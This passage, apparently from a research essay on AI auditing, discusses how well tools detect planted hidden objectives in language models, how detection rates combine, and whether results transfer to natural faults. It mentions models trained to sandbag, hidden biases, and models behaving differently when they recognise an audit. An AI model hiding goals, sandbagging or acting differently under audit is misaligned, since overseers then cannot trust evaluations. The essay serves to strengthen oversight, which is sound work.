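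Another option is to use two tools and investigate a model if either raises an alarm. If each tool misses 30% of objectives, both will miss 9% if their errors are independent, 19.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 30% if they miss exactly the same objectives. Using two tools can also produce more false alarms. If each flags 10% of clean models, together they could flag up to 20%.

Errors are likely to be correlated when two tools read the same activations or when an objective is hard to find. But tools can complement each other. With chat alone, the *AuditBench* agent detected concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. When it also had results from the automated auditor Petri, it detected them in 37 and 41 runs. Auditing separately with each setup would have caught at least 79% of these cases, compared with about 60% for either alone.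 Giving the agent both sources at once did not achieve this, because the agent relied too heavily on Petri's results and asked the model fewer questions. Developers should therefore test a combination as a single tool, by counting how many planted objectives it misses.

Engineers plan for the largest crack an inspection could have missed. Adapting this practice may give AI developers the closest equivalent to a structural margin. A developer could assume that a model has an objective just small enough to escape the audit, and ask whether the other safeguards would contain the harm. This would work best for objectives that do a little damage each time, and would be much less reassuring for one that could cause a disaster the first time it appeared.

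### Whether the results would transfer

The most obvious objection to using planted objectives is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how realistic a model with a planted objective is by comparing it with the original model on general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations. The models in one public collection kept only 86% of the original's chat score, and their written reasoning was often easy to tell from the original's.

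But more realistic models were not always harder to audit. Wang and colleagues audited each of their 163 models three times. Among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more evidence of the bias in both their written reasoning and their activations. Among the models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality showed less evidence of it in their activations. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models might be harder to detect than natural ones, because models trained directly to sandbag don't have to reason about it in writing. Nobody can yet correct a detection rate for the difference between planted and natural faults, but the organisers can at least report a separate rate for each training method and rely on the lowest.

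Unlike a passive specimen, a capable model may also act differently when it recognises an audit, in which case the rate measured in a trial will probably be too high.

A good result on one model may not hold for another. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second base model, the training methods that made quirks easiest to find sometimes differed, so they advise retesting a tool on each new base model. The problem is more direct for sparse autoencoders, because developers have to train a new one for each model.

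A full trial for every release would be expensive, so developers might use a shorter check, as aircraft manufacturers do when they show that their printed metal matches the metal behind a published strength value. Suppose a tool has been shown to detect 90% of planted objectives, and the developer plants ten in the new model and requires the tool to find at least eight. The tool would pass 93% of the time if its detection rate were still 90%, about half the time if the rate had fallen to 75%, and only about 5% of the time if it had fallen to 50%. Ten cases would therefore usually catch a large decline but often miss a moderate one.
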